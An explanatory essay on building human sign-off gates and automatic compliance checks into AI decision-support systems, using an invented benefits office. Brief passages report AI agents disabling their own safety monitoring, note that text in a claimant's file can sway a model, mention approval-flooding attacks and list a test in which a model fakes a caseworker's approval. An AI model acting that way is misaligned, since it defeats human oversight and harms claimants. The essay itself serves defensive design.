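# Building human sign-off and compliance checks into AI decision-support software

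## What it means to build a procedure into software

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or ranks, while a person or organisation remains responsible for the decision. Doctors use such systems to choose treatments, banks to assess loan applications, and public agencies to check benefit claims for errors. Organisations usually have procedures for such decisions. For example, a trained person may have to sign a decision before it takes effect, or the applicant may have a right to reply first.

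Staff can miss a step in a written procedure through haste or habit. Building the procedure into software means that the program staff use to record decisions also checks whether the required steps have been taken, and does not record a decision until they have. The idea is older than AI, but a system that produces hundreds of recommendations a day also creates hundreds of chances to skip a step.

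Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, has a current example in its WISeR trial. The trial brings AI into prior authorisation, the process in which an insurer reviews a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. It is due to run from 2026 to 2031, and the Medicare agency has stated that licensed clinicians will make the final decisions, according to *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025), a notice from the American College of Physicians. The law firm Mintz (2025) explained that technology companies carry out the reviews and earn a percentage of the resulting savings if they meet performance targets, and that a licensed clinician must review each denial. The companies can therefore gain from denials, so it matters a good deal whether a clinician reviews every one.

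### From recommendation to recorded decision

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats decision-support systems as partially automated. They help a user analyse data and compare options but leave the decision to the user. By the time a recommendation appears on screen, however, the software has already selected some data as relevant and drawn inferences from them, and the user may see only the result. Durham police in England, for example, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool.

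For a benefit claim, the system typically takes the claimant's form and the agency's existing data and produces a recommendation, such as "refuse: income above the limit". A caseworker sees the recommendation, accepts or changes it, and enters a decision in the case record. The decision takes effect through this entry, which other programs use to start or stop payments, print the letter to the claimant and set the deadline for an appeal. Before the decision is entered, a caseworker can correct a mistaken recommendation without harming the claimant beyond some delay. Afterwards, the claimant usually has to notice the mistake and challenge it.

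Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported that several US states now use AI at this stage of SNAP, the food assistance programme also known as food stamps. Michigan's system, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors in a case before a worker approves it. It carried out 17,500 reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. A state spokesperson said the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much correcting the specialists have to do.

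Wrong findings can do harm once they take effect. Michigan's earlier unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, Blake noted. When the state reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations, it found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

### Instructing, reminding and enforcing

Suppose an agency has a rule that a trained caseworker must sign every refusal. It can apply the rule in three ways:

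- It can instruct. The rule goes into the staff manual and the training course, and the agency relies on caseworkers to remember it.
- It can remind. A message about the signature appears whenever a caseworker opens the refusal screen, and the caseworker can close the message and carry on.
- It can enforce. The software does not record the refusal until the signature exists.

ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, a guide to preventing medication errors, ranks safety measures by how little they depend on human memory and attention. Rules and policies are in the lowest group, because staff break them so often that they are "unreliable". Warnings, reminders and checklists are in the middle group. The highest group includes forcing functions, design features that prevent something from happening until certain conditions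 hold. One example concerns vincristine, a cancer drug that can kill if injected around the spine instead of into a vein. ECRI recommends that the hospital's record system give prescribers no way to change the route, whereas a warning would depend on the prescriber reading it.

ECRI bases the ranking on the general science of human error and gives no trial results for it. Enforcement takes more planning and money than a memo or a pop-up message, and ECRI advises organisations to combine measures from all the groups instead of relying on one. Both points also apply outside hospitals. A caseworker who doesn't know why a block exists may sign just to clear it, so staff still need training that explains the rule being enforced.

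The US Government Accountability Office, a public auditor, sets the internal control rules for federal agencies. The latest revision, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), also emphasizes preventive controls, which stop an error before it takes effect rather than finding it later.

Software can also strictly enforce a weak safeguard. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* lists interlocks, devices that physically or electronically block a wrong step, among its stronger actions, and double checks by a second person among its weaker ones. ECRI ranks independent double checks slightly higher, in its middle group. A program that requires a second signature combines an interlock with a double check. Nobody can forget the signature, but the protection it gives still depends on how well the second person checks.

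### Sign-offs, approval gates and compliance checks

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a particular decision. A click from a shared team login does not qualify, because it does not show who gave the approval. A manager's general statement that the system's recommendations are acceptable does not qualify either, because it does not refer to a particular decision.

An approval gate holds a case until the software finds evidence that the right person has approved it. A compliance check automatically compares facts about the case, such as dates, amounts or missing documents, with a stated rule, and involves no human judgement. The two are easy to confuse because both can stop a case and may show the user the same red message.

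Software developers use approval gates and compliance checks every day. Many teams store their code on GitHub, a website where one developer proposes a change and others comment before it joins the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two conditions that a team can set. The team can require a certain number of approving reviews from people, which makes an approval gate. It can also require that automatic tests pass, which are compliance checks if they test for a rule the team has written down. With both conditions on, a change joins the main version only if the reviewers approve it and the tests pass. Teams can also have GitHub cancel an approval if someone later alters the change, so that the approval covers only what the reviewer saw.

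Neither human sign-off nor a compliance check shows that a decision is correct. A caseworker may refuse a claimant for earning too much, with the signature in place, the full reply period allowed and every check passed, when the income figure belongs to someone else with the same name. A compliance check works on the data in the record, so a wrong figure passes as easily as a right one, and a caseworker who trusts the figure will sign. The letter asking for documents may also have gone to an old address, so the full waiting period passed without the claimant knowing about it.

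In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An approval gate can easily create this illusion because it reliably produces signatures but does not itself give reviewers the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result. Signatures alone therefore do not show that meaningful human review took place, which matters when an organisation describes its controls.

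### Older forms of the same controls

Organisations required second signatures long before they had computers. An Act of 1894 required two members of an English or Welsh parish council, the lowest tier of local government, to sign every payment order, and Parliament kept the rule almost unchanged in 1972. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Payments by parish and community councils and charter trustees* (2012) sets out why the government wanted to repeal it. The rule suited cheques but fitted electronic payment badly. An attempt in 2001 to allow electronic payments while keeping both signatures had failed because the banking services of the time made it hard for two people to sign one electronic payment.

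The Department for Communities and Local Government also thought that where members of larger councils signed numerous cheques, their check on each one might become less effective, though it gave no figures to support this judgement. It suggested a tiered system in which a clerk could make small payments alone. The legal requirement for two signatures ended on 12 March 2014, as the minister, Lewis (2014), told Parliament in *Parish Council Payments*. Councils remained free to keep requiring two signatures, and *Safeguarding Public Money* (2020), a guide for local councils, still calls this good practice.

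The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter than the parish council's, which let any two members sign. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person concept, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon in a way that would let them tamper with it. Both members of the team must know the task's safety requirements, be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act", and step in to stop one.

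The closest precedent for the approval gate is the electronic signature in regulated industries. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, governs the electronic records that makers of drugs, foods and other products keep for the Food and Drug Administration. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must stay linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another record by ordinary means. The software must let only authorised people sign and, where appropriate, enforce the permitted order of steps. These provisions cover most of what a sign-off needs as evidence. They also require suitable training for users, but they contain no test of how carefully a person read a record before signing it.

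### An invented benefits office

The following example is invented, and its figures come from no real agency. A benefits office uses a decision-support system that reads each claim and recommends an outcome. The office receives 400 recommendations a day, of which 120 are refusals. Its written procedure has three rules about refusals:

- Nobody may record a refusal until a trained caseworker has read the file and signed.
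- If the refusal affects a household with children, a second officer must sign as well.
- Before any refusal, the claimant must have had 14 days to supply missing documents.

The caseworker's signature needs an approval gate, and the 14-day rule needs a compliance check. The rule about children needs both, because the software must check whether the household includes a child and, if it does, hold the case until a different officer gives a second approval. This is an example of separation of duties, a rule that different people must carry out different steps of one case.

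Parts of putting these rules into software are simple, but the office has to settle several things before its engineers can start. The first is where to put the block. If it exists only on the caseworker's screen, it won't apply to a refusal that reaches the record by another route, such as an overnight transfer from the recommendation system.

Software can test only some of the rules in a procedure. It can count 14 days from the date on a letter, and it can look up whether a household has children if the record is up to date. Where the procedure requires a caseworker to read a file, software can register that the caseworker opened it but can't directly establish that they read it.

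The office also has to choose how strict the software should be. The second officer may be ill on a day when 30 families are waiting for an answer. A claimant may reply on the third day that the missing document does not exist, which makes the remaining 11 days of waiting pointless. Somebody may need the power to override the software in such cases, and the office must decide who that is and what they have to record.

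Whether the signer really reviews each file is harder to answer. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 120 refusals takes 20 hours of staff time every working day, not counting second signatures. If the office sets aside less time than that, its caseworkers can keep up only by reading less, and the software will still accept their signatures.

Finally, someone has to maintain these checks. The legal staff may change 14 days to 21, or the supplier may update the system so that it labels refusals differently and the gate no longer recognises them. The office needs people who would notice such changes and who have the authority and skill to correct the checks.

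## How software blocks a decision until a person has signed

Engineers usually build an approval gate as a state machine, which lists the states a case can be in and the moves the software permits between them. A case is in exactly one state at a time, and attempting a move that isn't listed produces an error.

Six states are enough for the benefits office's refusals. A refusal is *drafted* while staff can still edit it, *awaiting review* once someone submits it for signature, and *approved* once everyone required by the procedure has signed. It becomes *rejected* if a reviewer disagrees with the draft, and *expired* if nobody deals with it in time. A *recorded* refusal is in the official record and has taken effect. "Rejected" refers to the reviewer's decision on the draft, not the caseworker's decision to refuse the claim, so a rejection usually helps the claimant.

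| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Awaiting review | The compliance checks pass, including the 14 days for documents, and the software saves a fixed version of the draft |
| Awaiting review | Approved | Every required signer has signed that version and had the authority to sign it |
| Awaiting review | Rejected | A signer with that authority turns the draft down |
| Awaiting review | Expired | The review deadline passes |
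| Approved | Recorded | At the moment of writing, the approval is still valid and matches the draft |
| Approved | Expired | The approval reaches its age limit before the refusal enters the record |
| Expired | Awaiting review | Someone reopens the review with a new deadline, and earlier signatures no longer count |
| Awaiting review, approved, rejected or expired | Drafted | Someone changes the content, which creates a new version and cancels every signature |

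Approvals expire because a claimant's situation may change after people sign. An approval signed three weeks ago, for example, doesn't reflect a job loss the claimant has reported since.

The gate has to guarantee that no refusal enters the record unless a valid approval of that same version came first. Stated exactly:

> The software records version *v* of case *c* at time *t* only if every required signer approved that version before *t* and those approvals had neither expired nor been cancelled by *t*.

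The word "earlier" excludes a signature that someone adds the next morning to complete the file. Naming the case and version prevents anyone from reusing a signature from another claim or an older draft of the same claim.

Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that it rules out a bad event but does not guarantee that any case will finish. A gate that blocked every refusal forever would satisfy it, so the office also has to make sure that a properly reviewed case can get through.

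### Closing the other routes to the record

If engineers build the gate only by hiding the "Record refusal" button until the signatures exist, a refusal can still be recorded without them. For example, a nightly bulk import of decisions and a tool that support staff use to correct records would both bypass the button.

The remedy is to let only one program, the recording service, add decisions to the official record. The screen, the import and the correction tool must all send their decisions to this service, which holds the only account with write permission and checks every decision for a valid approval. The database can also check that each refusal has a matching approval before storing it, which guards against mistakes in the recording service.

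AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks through other software, make this arrangement more important. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approval of agents' work, uses code changes on GitHub as an example. Before agents, the person who approved a change typically also held the login used to make it, so the change could not easily happen without them. An agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without approval. The design therefore gives the login only to an adapter, a program between the agent and the outside system that checks the pending action against the stored approval before carrying it out.

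A log entry cannot replace that comparison. A line reading "sent to Ben for approval" describes a past event but does not authorize the next one. *Guarded Commits* makes the same point: "Logs are not commit predicates." The recording service must look up the approval itself at the moment of writing. It must also check and write in one database transaction, which either completes as a whole or has no effect. Otherwise someone could edit the draft between the check and the write.

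The recording service should take the signer's identity from the login system, never from a name that a user or another program has entered in a field. It should then check whether that person had the required training on the day they signed.

A rule that requires approval for a specific action can also be too narrow, because a different action can have the same effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends attaching approval to the effect of an action.

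The design also stores which rule sent an action for approval, so an auditor can confirm that one rule covered every route. In the benefits office, a caseworker who cannot refuse a claim without a signature might still be able to close it as withdrawn or award a payment of zero. The family gets no money in all three cases, so the gate should cover each of them.

### Tying the approval to the content

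To link a signature to one draft, the software calculates a hash, a short code derived from every character of the content. Changing one digit of an income figure produces a different hash. The software stores the hash with each signature, and the recording service calculates it again before it records the decision. If the hashes differ, the approval does not apply. GitHub's option to cancel an approval after a later change serves the same purpose.

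The office must decide what goes into the hash. If it covers only the outcome, "refuse", someone can change the reason, the start date or the letter after the signatures. If it covers everything in the file, including the time someone last opened it, approvals will lapse over trivial changes. A sensible hash covers the claimant's identity, the outcome, the reasons, the amounts and dates, the letter, and a fixed copy of the evidence. The evidence is easy to forget, and *Guarded Commits* reports that workflows rarely preserve what the reviewer saw as a fixed object, so later steps can mix it with newer material.

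A matching hash also gives little protection if the screen showed the signer something else, such as an AI-written summary that left out a payslip. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests a design that addresses this for AI agents. A gateway that the agent cannot reach builds the approval message from the exact action, and the approver's phone signs the hash of that action. The gateway then carries out only the action it has stored. Using a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. In tests with a simulated human approver, attacks that flooded the approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

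Some approval screens let the reviewer make corrections. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the simplest agent tools offer only "allow" and "deny", while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject. Editing saves time when a draft letter has a small mistake, but it creates a new version. If a case needs two signatures and the second officer corrects the letter, the first officer has not approved the new version and needs to see it.

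### Separation of duties

The best-known treatment of separation of duties in computing dates from 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial security. They argued that military systems mainly protected secrets, whereas businesses mainly needed to prevent fraud and error in their records.

In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who did all four could pay for goods that never arrived. A computer cannot check directly what is in the warehouse, so entries by different people serve as an indirect check that the record matches the world. It also cannot check directly whether the income figure in a benefit file is correct.

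Their model also includes most of the rules an approval gate needs. Users may change protected data only through programs that someone has certified as keeping the data valid. The system must authenticate each user and keep a list of who may run which program on which data, and the list must maintain separation of duties. No one who certifies a program or its list of users may run that program.

In response to the paper, computer scientists, auditors' representatives and government security staff met in October 1987 to work towards a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland later examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and concluded that it had a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.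 An organisation can therefore use the rules as a guide to what a gate needs without treating each one as compulsory.

Most organisations now give permissions to roles, such as "caseworker" or "second officer", and then assign people to the roles. This approach, called role-based access control, has two standard ways to keep such roles separate. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both but may not use them in the same login session.

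Limiting the roles a person can use in one login session is too weak for the benefits office, because Carla could sign a refusal as caseworker in the morning, log out, and sign it again as second officer in the afternoon. The gate has to check that two different people signed each case, whatever roles they used and whenever they logged in.

### When nobody is left to sign

Separation of duties can leave a case with no eligible signer. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (Dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as a conflict between following the business's rules (compliance) and keeping the business working (continuity).

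The workflow satisfiability problem is to assign a permitted user to every step of a workflow without breaking a constraint. As *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) sets it out, the inputs are the steps and their order, the users, a list of who may perform which step, and the constraints, such as "steps 1 and 2 need different people".

Suppose four people in the benefits office handle refusals for families. Amal, Ben and Carla may give the first signature, and Carla and Dev may give the second. There are five valid pairs:

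- Amal first, then Carla or Dev
- Ben first, then Carla or Dev
- Carla first, then Dev

On Monday Carla gives the first signature on a refusal. On Tuesday Dev falls ill. Carla is now the only person at work authorized to give second signatures, but she cannot give this one because she gave the first. The case is stuck even though three of the four signers are at their desks.

The rota would have passed an obvious test, because a valid pair remains if any one of the four is absent before a case starts. Wang and Li, whose work dos Santos and Ranise survey, call this property static resiliency. They also define decremental resiliency, in which people may drop out partway through a case and not return, and dynamic resiliency, in which people may leave and come back. The team can cope with one person being absent from the start, but not with one dropping out partway through.

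The office can prevent the problem by removing Carla's permission to give first signatures on family cases. Amal or Ben then always signs first, and Carla or Dev signs second, so if any one person is absent at any point, someone else can still finish the case.

The office can resolve the stuck case by reopening the review, which cancels Carla's signature, and asking Amal to sign first and Carla second. This takes Amal ten minutes and breaks no rule. If Carla and Dev are both away, however, rearranging the signatures doesn't help. Dos Santos and Ranise note that an administrator can then grant someone extra permission, which weakens compliance, or cancel the case, which harms continuity. The office could also wait, or use an emergency override if its procedure provides for one.

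Software can look for such dead ends in advance. Wang and Li proved the general problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. But the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps, and a refusal needs only two signatures. With 40 staff there are 1,600 ways to assign them, which a computer can check almost instantly. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) gives a reason to check besides illness. Each kind of resiliency also corresponds to a family of attacks, in which someone stops the work by keeping the right people away.

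### When the deadline passes

A case may also stall because eligible signers are busy. The office then has four choices, and their effects depend on what the draft would do.

The software can hold the case until someone signs. This prevents an unsigned refusal from taking effect, but new claimants get neither money nor a decision they can appeal while they wait. People who already receive payments keep getting them, so the delay harms them much less, though it may cost the office money.

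If nobody signs before the timeout, the software can reject the draft automatically. If the draft is a refusal, the claim goes back to a caseworker for fresh work. Rejecting a draft award would delay a payment that the family may need, so using one setting for every kind of decision would treat some claimants badly. The office must also make sure that "reject on timeout" rejects only the draft and does not refuse the claim.

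Escalation sends the case to another eligible person, such as a team leader. This works well when one caseworker is ill or has missed a message, but badly when the whole team is short of time, because the team leader receives the overflow and has even less time for each file.

The last choice is to approve by default, so that silence counts as consent. Decisions can then take effect without a signature, which the gate is meant to prevent. Reviewing the office's 120 daily refusals takes 20 hours of staff time. If the office provides only 15, its staff can review 90, and once the backlog reaches the deadline, about 30 refusals a day will take effect unsigned. An organisation may reasonably let some minor, reversible actions proceed unless someone objects, but it should call this an opportunity to object and not record it as a sign-off.

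The safest way to handle refusals is probably to escalate once and then hold, and to show managers a daily count of waiting cases. Without the count, managers would not see when a staffing problem is leaving cases on hold.

### The Unified Policy Architecture

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, published in September 2026 by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, describes a design with several of these features. Software from the company SuperAgentX AI compares each action an AI agent attempts with a set of written policies and returns Allow, Deny or Approve. The name "Approve" is slightly misleading, because it means that the action still needs approval.

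The software then suspends the action and sends it to someone with a stated role. In a banking example, an agent may place a temporary hold on a suspicious transaction by itself, but a fraud officer must approve blocking the account. The action continues if the officer approves it and ends if the officer rejects it. If nobody answers in time, the action either ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's settings, which include no option to approve by default. The software returns Deny for any action that matches no policy.

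A real gate would need to account for how the formal model resolves conflicts between policies. The model compares their priority numbers first, then ranks Deny above Approve and Approve above Allow. An Allow policy with a higher number would therefore override a policy that requires a person's approval.

The work is mainly a design, with some tests of the software that applies the policies. The software gave the expected result in all nine basic cases and usually took about 3 milliseconds or less with up to 1,000 policies. On a benchmark of 1,400 scenarios from seven fields, including banking, healthcare and government, it was right 94.1 per cent of the time, which leaves about 83 errors. The overall score does not show how many of these wrongly blocked an action, which causes delay, and how many wrongly allowed one, which defeats the purpose of the gate.

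These tests measure whether the software asks for approval when it should, but they do not follow a case through approval, rejection or timeout. There is not yet evidence that the complete gate works. For a future benchmark, Raghav and colleagues list the rate at which irreversible actions run without the required approval as one measure. They leave the effectiveness of human approval to future work.

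They acknowledge that the guarantees of any approval gate cover only the actions that pass through it. They recommend listing every path by which a system can change something outside its boundary and marking each one as controlled, blocked or an accepted risk. In the benefits office, the list would include the caseworkers' screen, the nightly import, the correction tool and the database administrators' accounts. The office may have to accept some risk from the administrators, since somebody must be able to repair the database.

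### Rules in a model's instructions

An organisation could instead put the rule in the instructions it gives an AI model: "Never record a refusal until a caseworker has approved it." Like a line in a staff manual, this works only if it is followed. A language model generates its output from all the text it receives, so a claimant's letter or a note in the file can also influence the output, by accident or because someone wrote it for that purpose. The model may treat a message such as "looks fine" as approval, and a new version may follow the same instruction differently.

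In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A gate outside the model works regardless of the model's interpretation. If the model has no login that can write to the record, it cannot record an unapproved refusal. The model must also be unable to change the gate. Raghav and colleagues recommend keeping the policies and the stored evidence out of the governed agents' reach.

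An external gate can still rely on a model to describe the action it checks. In the Unified Policy Architecture, a language model can translate a plain-language request into a standard description, such as "read the sales database", before the software applies the policies. The application adds the user's identity separately, so text in the request cannot change it. But if the model described a refusal as a harmless update, the software would apply the wrong policy. Only one worked example tests this translation, and Raghav and colleagues accept that it needs broader tests. The benefits office can avoid the problem by having the recording service check the actual change to the record instead of a model's description of it.

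Instructing the model to wait for approval is still useful alongside the gate. A model that usually waits will make fewer failed attempts, so staff will have fewer errors to investigate.

### One refusal from draft to record

A mother of two claims support from the benefits office. The decision-support system finds a monthly income of 2,310, which is above the limit of 2,200, and recommends refusal. The office wrote to her on 1 June to ask for payslips. When a caseworker tries to submit the draft on 9 June, the software returns an error because 14 days have not passed since the letter. The submission succeeds on 16 June. The software then saves version 1, calculates its hash and moves the case to "awaiting review".

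Ben reads the file and signs at 10:05. The household includes children, so the case stays in awaiting review until Dev signs at 11:30. The case is then approved, and a program that sends approved decisions to the recording service adds it to that evening's list.

At 14:10 the claimant calls, and Amal notices that someone has mistyped the claimant's income. Amal corrects it to 2,230, the figure on the payslip. The software saves version 2, cancels both signatures and returns the case to "drafted" status. At 18:00 the program sends version 1 from its outdated list. The recording service finds no valid approval and returns an error.

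The next morning Amal submits version 2. Ben and Dev see the corrected figure, which is still above the limit, and both sign again. The recording service confirms that the hash matches and writes the refusal to the record in the same transaction. If the payslip had shown 2,130, the claimant would have been below the limit, but a gate that tied the signatures only to the word "refuse" would have kept the signatures after Amal's correction and recorded the refusal anyway.

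### Attempts that should fail

Engineers can test the gate by trying to get round it. With six states there are 30 possible moves from one state to another, and the table of transitions allows 11, so a test program can try the other 19 and confirm that each produces an error. The engineers should also try the following, none of which should put a refusal in the official record:

- recording an unsigned refusal through the screen, the nightly import and the correction tool
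- writing a refusal directly to the database from an ordinary staff account
- signing from a shared login, or as someone whose training has lapsed
- giving both signatures as the same person, using different roles or on different days
- changing one digit after approval and then recording the refusal
- editing the draft in one window while recording it in another
- attaching a signature from one claim to a different claim
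- recording a refusal after a reviewer has rejected it or the approval has expired
- leaving a draft unsigned until the review deadline passes
- recording a refusal while the program that stores approvals is switched off
- closing the claim or setting the payment to zero without the signatures that a refusal needs
- having the AI model send a message that a caseworker has approved the refusal

A gate that blocked everything would pass all of these tests. So the engineers also need to submit a refusal that meets every condition, with the right signatures on the current version, and confirm that it reaches the record.

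## How a written rule becomes an automatic check

A compliance check is often harder to build than an approval gate, because whoever wrote the rule usually expected readers to fill in what it left out. Before engineers can code a rule, someone has to decide which parts software can test and state those parts more exactly than the written procedure does.

### Which requirements software can test

Some requirements depend only on facts in the data, such as the date of a letter or the identities of two signers. Checking them by software produces the same result every time, so the office can let the software block a case, provided the data are reliable.

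Other requirements depend on interpretation. Suppose the benefits office's procedure also says that the letter asking for documents must be clear. A program can test whether the letter names the missing document and gives a deadline, but a letter can do both and still confuse its reader. A language model can assess the wording, though it will sometimes be wrong. Both methods are good enough to flag a letter for a caseworker but not to block a case, because blocking would delay some claims whose letters had nothing wrong with them.

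People who agree on the facts of a case can still judge it differently. If a claimant sends her payslips two days late, two careful officers may disagree about whether refusing her claim is proportionate. Software can send the case to an officer and require a written reason, but it cannot determine whether the reason is good.

| Requirement | What settles it | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
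| The claimant had 14 days to reply | Dates in the record | Block the refusal until the period ends |
| A different officer gave the second signature | The signers' identities | Block the refusal until this is true |
| The letter asking for documents was clear | A reading of the letter | Flag doubtful letters for a caseworker |
| The refusal is proportionate | A person's judgement | Send the case to an officer and require a reason |

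One sentence in a procedure may mix all of these, as in "claimants must have a reasonable time to answer a clear request". The office can split the sentence and treat each part separately. It can also replace "a reasonable time" with "14 days", which makes the requirement testable but gives the caseworker less freedom to fit the period to the claimant.

### The 14-day rule as an exact condition

A caseworker would have little trouble applying the rule that claimants must have had 14 days to supply missing documents, but to turn it into an automatic check, a programmer needs several details that the rule doesn't include.

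The rule does not specify when the period starts. The office posted its letter to the mother of two on 1 June. If the day of posting counts as day one, the period ends on 14 June and the office may refuse from 15 June. If counting starts the next day, the office may refuse from 16 June, the date on which the software accepted the draft in the earlier example. If the period runs from delivery and the post takes two days, the office has to wait until 18 June, so a refusal on 16 June would be two days early.

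The rule also does not specify whether weekends and public holidays count. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, while fourteen calendar days may end on a day when the office is closed and the claimant cannot hand anything in.

Records also have gaps. A blank posting date may mean that nobody posted the letter, or that somebody posted it and forgot to enter the date. Whoever wrote the rule probably never considered some cases, such as a letter that comes back undelivered or an early reply saying that the payslip does not exist.

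Suppose the office decides to count calendar days from the day after posting, and to extend a period that ends on a weekend or holiday to the next working day. The check then looks like this:

```
CHECK fourteen_days(case, today)

  if no required document is missing:
      return PASS

  if the posting date is blank or in the future:
      return CANNOT TELL

  if the letter came back undelivered:
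      return CANNOT TELL

  last_day = posting date + 14 days
  while last_day is a weekend or public holiday:
      last_day = last_day + 1 day

  if today is later than last_day:
      return PASS

  if the claimant has replied:
      return CANNOT TELL

  return FAIL
```

PASS lets the draft go forward for signature. FAIL keeps it in the drafted state until the period ends. CANNOT TELL sends the case to a caseworker, who might find the posting date in the post room's log, write to a new address, or read the claimant's reply and decide whether there is any point in waiting longer. The software detects that a reply has arrived but does not interpret it.

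The office needs the CANNOT TELL result for blank dates. If a blank date counted as a pass, the office could refuse people who never received a letter. Counting it as a fail would mean the case never moved, because waiting doesn't fill in the date.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to turn regulations into code, also allows a third answer when the record lacks a fact. It looks for violations and treats an unproven condition as no violation, because whoever alleges a breach has to prove it. A check that protects claimants needs the opposite default, because the office has to show that it gave the claimant her 14 days.

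### Policy as code

In the approach called policy as code, engineers put this check in a separate file instead of writing it into the program that displays the refusal screen. The application sends the facts of the case to another program, which evaluates the rule and returns a result. The caseworkers' screen, the nightly import and the recording service can then all use the same copy of the rule, and the legal staff can read it without reading the rest of the software.

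Raghav and colleagues describe the main policy languages. XACML is a standard from 2005 for writing access rules. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program that many engineers use to control cloud systems. Cedar is a newer language with a precise formal meaning, which lets software analyse the rules themselves. Rules in XACML and Cedar specify who may do what, to which record, and under what conditions. The 14-day rule fits this pattern if the office phrases it as a permission for a caseworker to submit a refusal once the reply period has ended.

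*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) traces the idea of coding the law itself to 1986, when Sergot and colleagues wrote parts of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

A separate file also makes it easier to keep old versions of a rule. Suppose the legal staff extend the reply period from 14 days to 21, starting on 1 July. A letter went out on 25 June, and a caseworker submits the refusal on 10 July. The refusal passes the check under the old version, because the period ended on 9 July, but fails under the new one, because the period runs until 16 July. The legal staff have to decide which version applies, since the software cannot determine this itself. The file should hold both versions with their starting dates, and the audit record should show which one the software used, so that staff can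 still explain the result a year later.

Each time someone edits the rule, a test program should run it on cases with known answers. For the 14-day rule, with 15 June as an ordinary working day and the payslips still missing, these might include:

| Letter posted | Situation | Refusal submitted | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | No reply | 15 June | Fail |
| 1 June | No reply | 16 June | Pass |
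| 1 June | Claimant replied on 3 June | 4 June | Cannot tell |
| 1 June | Letter came back | 16 June | Cannot tell |
| Blank | No reply | 16 June | Cannot tell |

Coded rules do contain errors that tests like these would catch. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public test sets for applying written policies, including the programs that mark the answers. In one scheduling task, the instructions allowed at most one hour between requests, but the marking program allowed 24 because it applied the one-hour limit only to tasks labelled "tight", and this one was labelled "tight priority". In a set of 300 tax cases, the reference program left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Restoring it changed 27 answers, including one in which a $387 refund became a $703 debt.

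Another tax program had two errors that cancelled out. It counted the taxpayer's father as a dependant twice and left out the taxpayer's own allowance. Each was worth $2,000, so the total was correct and the program passed. A test that compares only final answers can miss a wrong rule. Changing one fact at a time, such as removing the father, exposes the error.

### Checking the design, the live case and the log

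Researchers in business process compliance study how to show that an organisation's procedures follow the rules that govern them. They check compliance before the process runs, while a case is moving through it, and afterwards.

A design check examines a model of the process, such as the benefits office's table of states and transitions. Software can search every path through the model for one that reaches "recorded" without passing the 14-day check. This finds a missing step before it harms anyone. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) describes one such tool, Regorous, and explains that its results amount to a guarantee only when the tasks are fully automated and the software faithfully carries out the model. The guarantee no longer holds where staff choose what to do and when. Even a perfect design for the benefits office would not show whether anyone posted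 the letter on 1 June.

A run-time check tests a case in progress and can stop it. *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* (2022) gives separation of duties and deadlines as examples of requirements that need such a check, since they depend on who acted and when. The 14-day check and the comparison of the two signers are both run-time checks. Like the approval gate, they work only if the data is accurate and every refusal passes through them.

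By comparing the logs with the procedure afterwards, auditors can find refusals that the other checks missed. If the post room's log shows that every letter dated 1 June left the building on 3 June, an auditor can see that dozens of claimants lost two days, which no check of a single case would have revealed. Auditors can also compare an agency's stated reasons with the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) sets out a design that does this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, by testing the explanation in the agency's notice against coded eligibility rules. But these checks come too late to prevent the harm, and auditors cannot check an event that the log leaves out.

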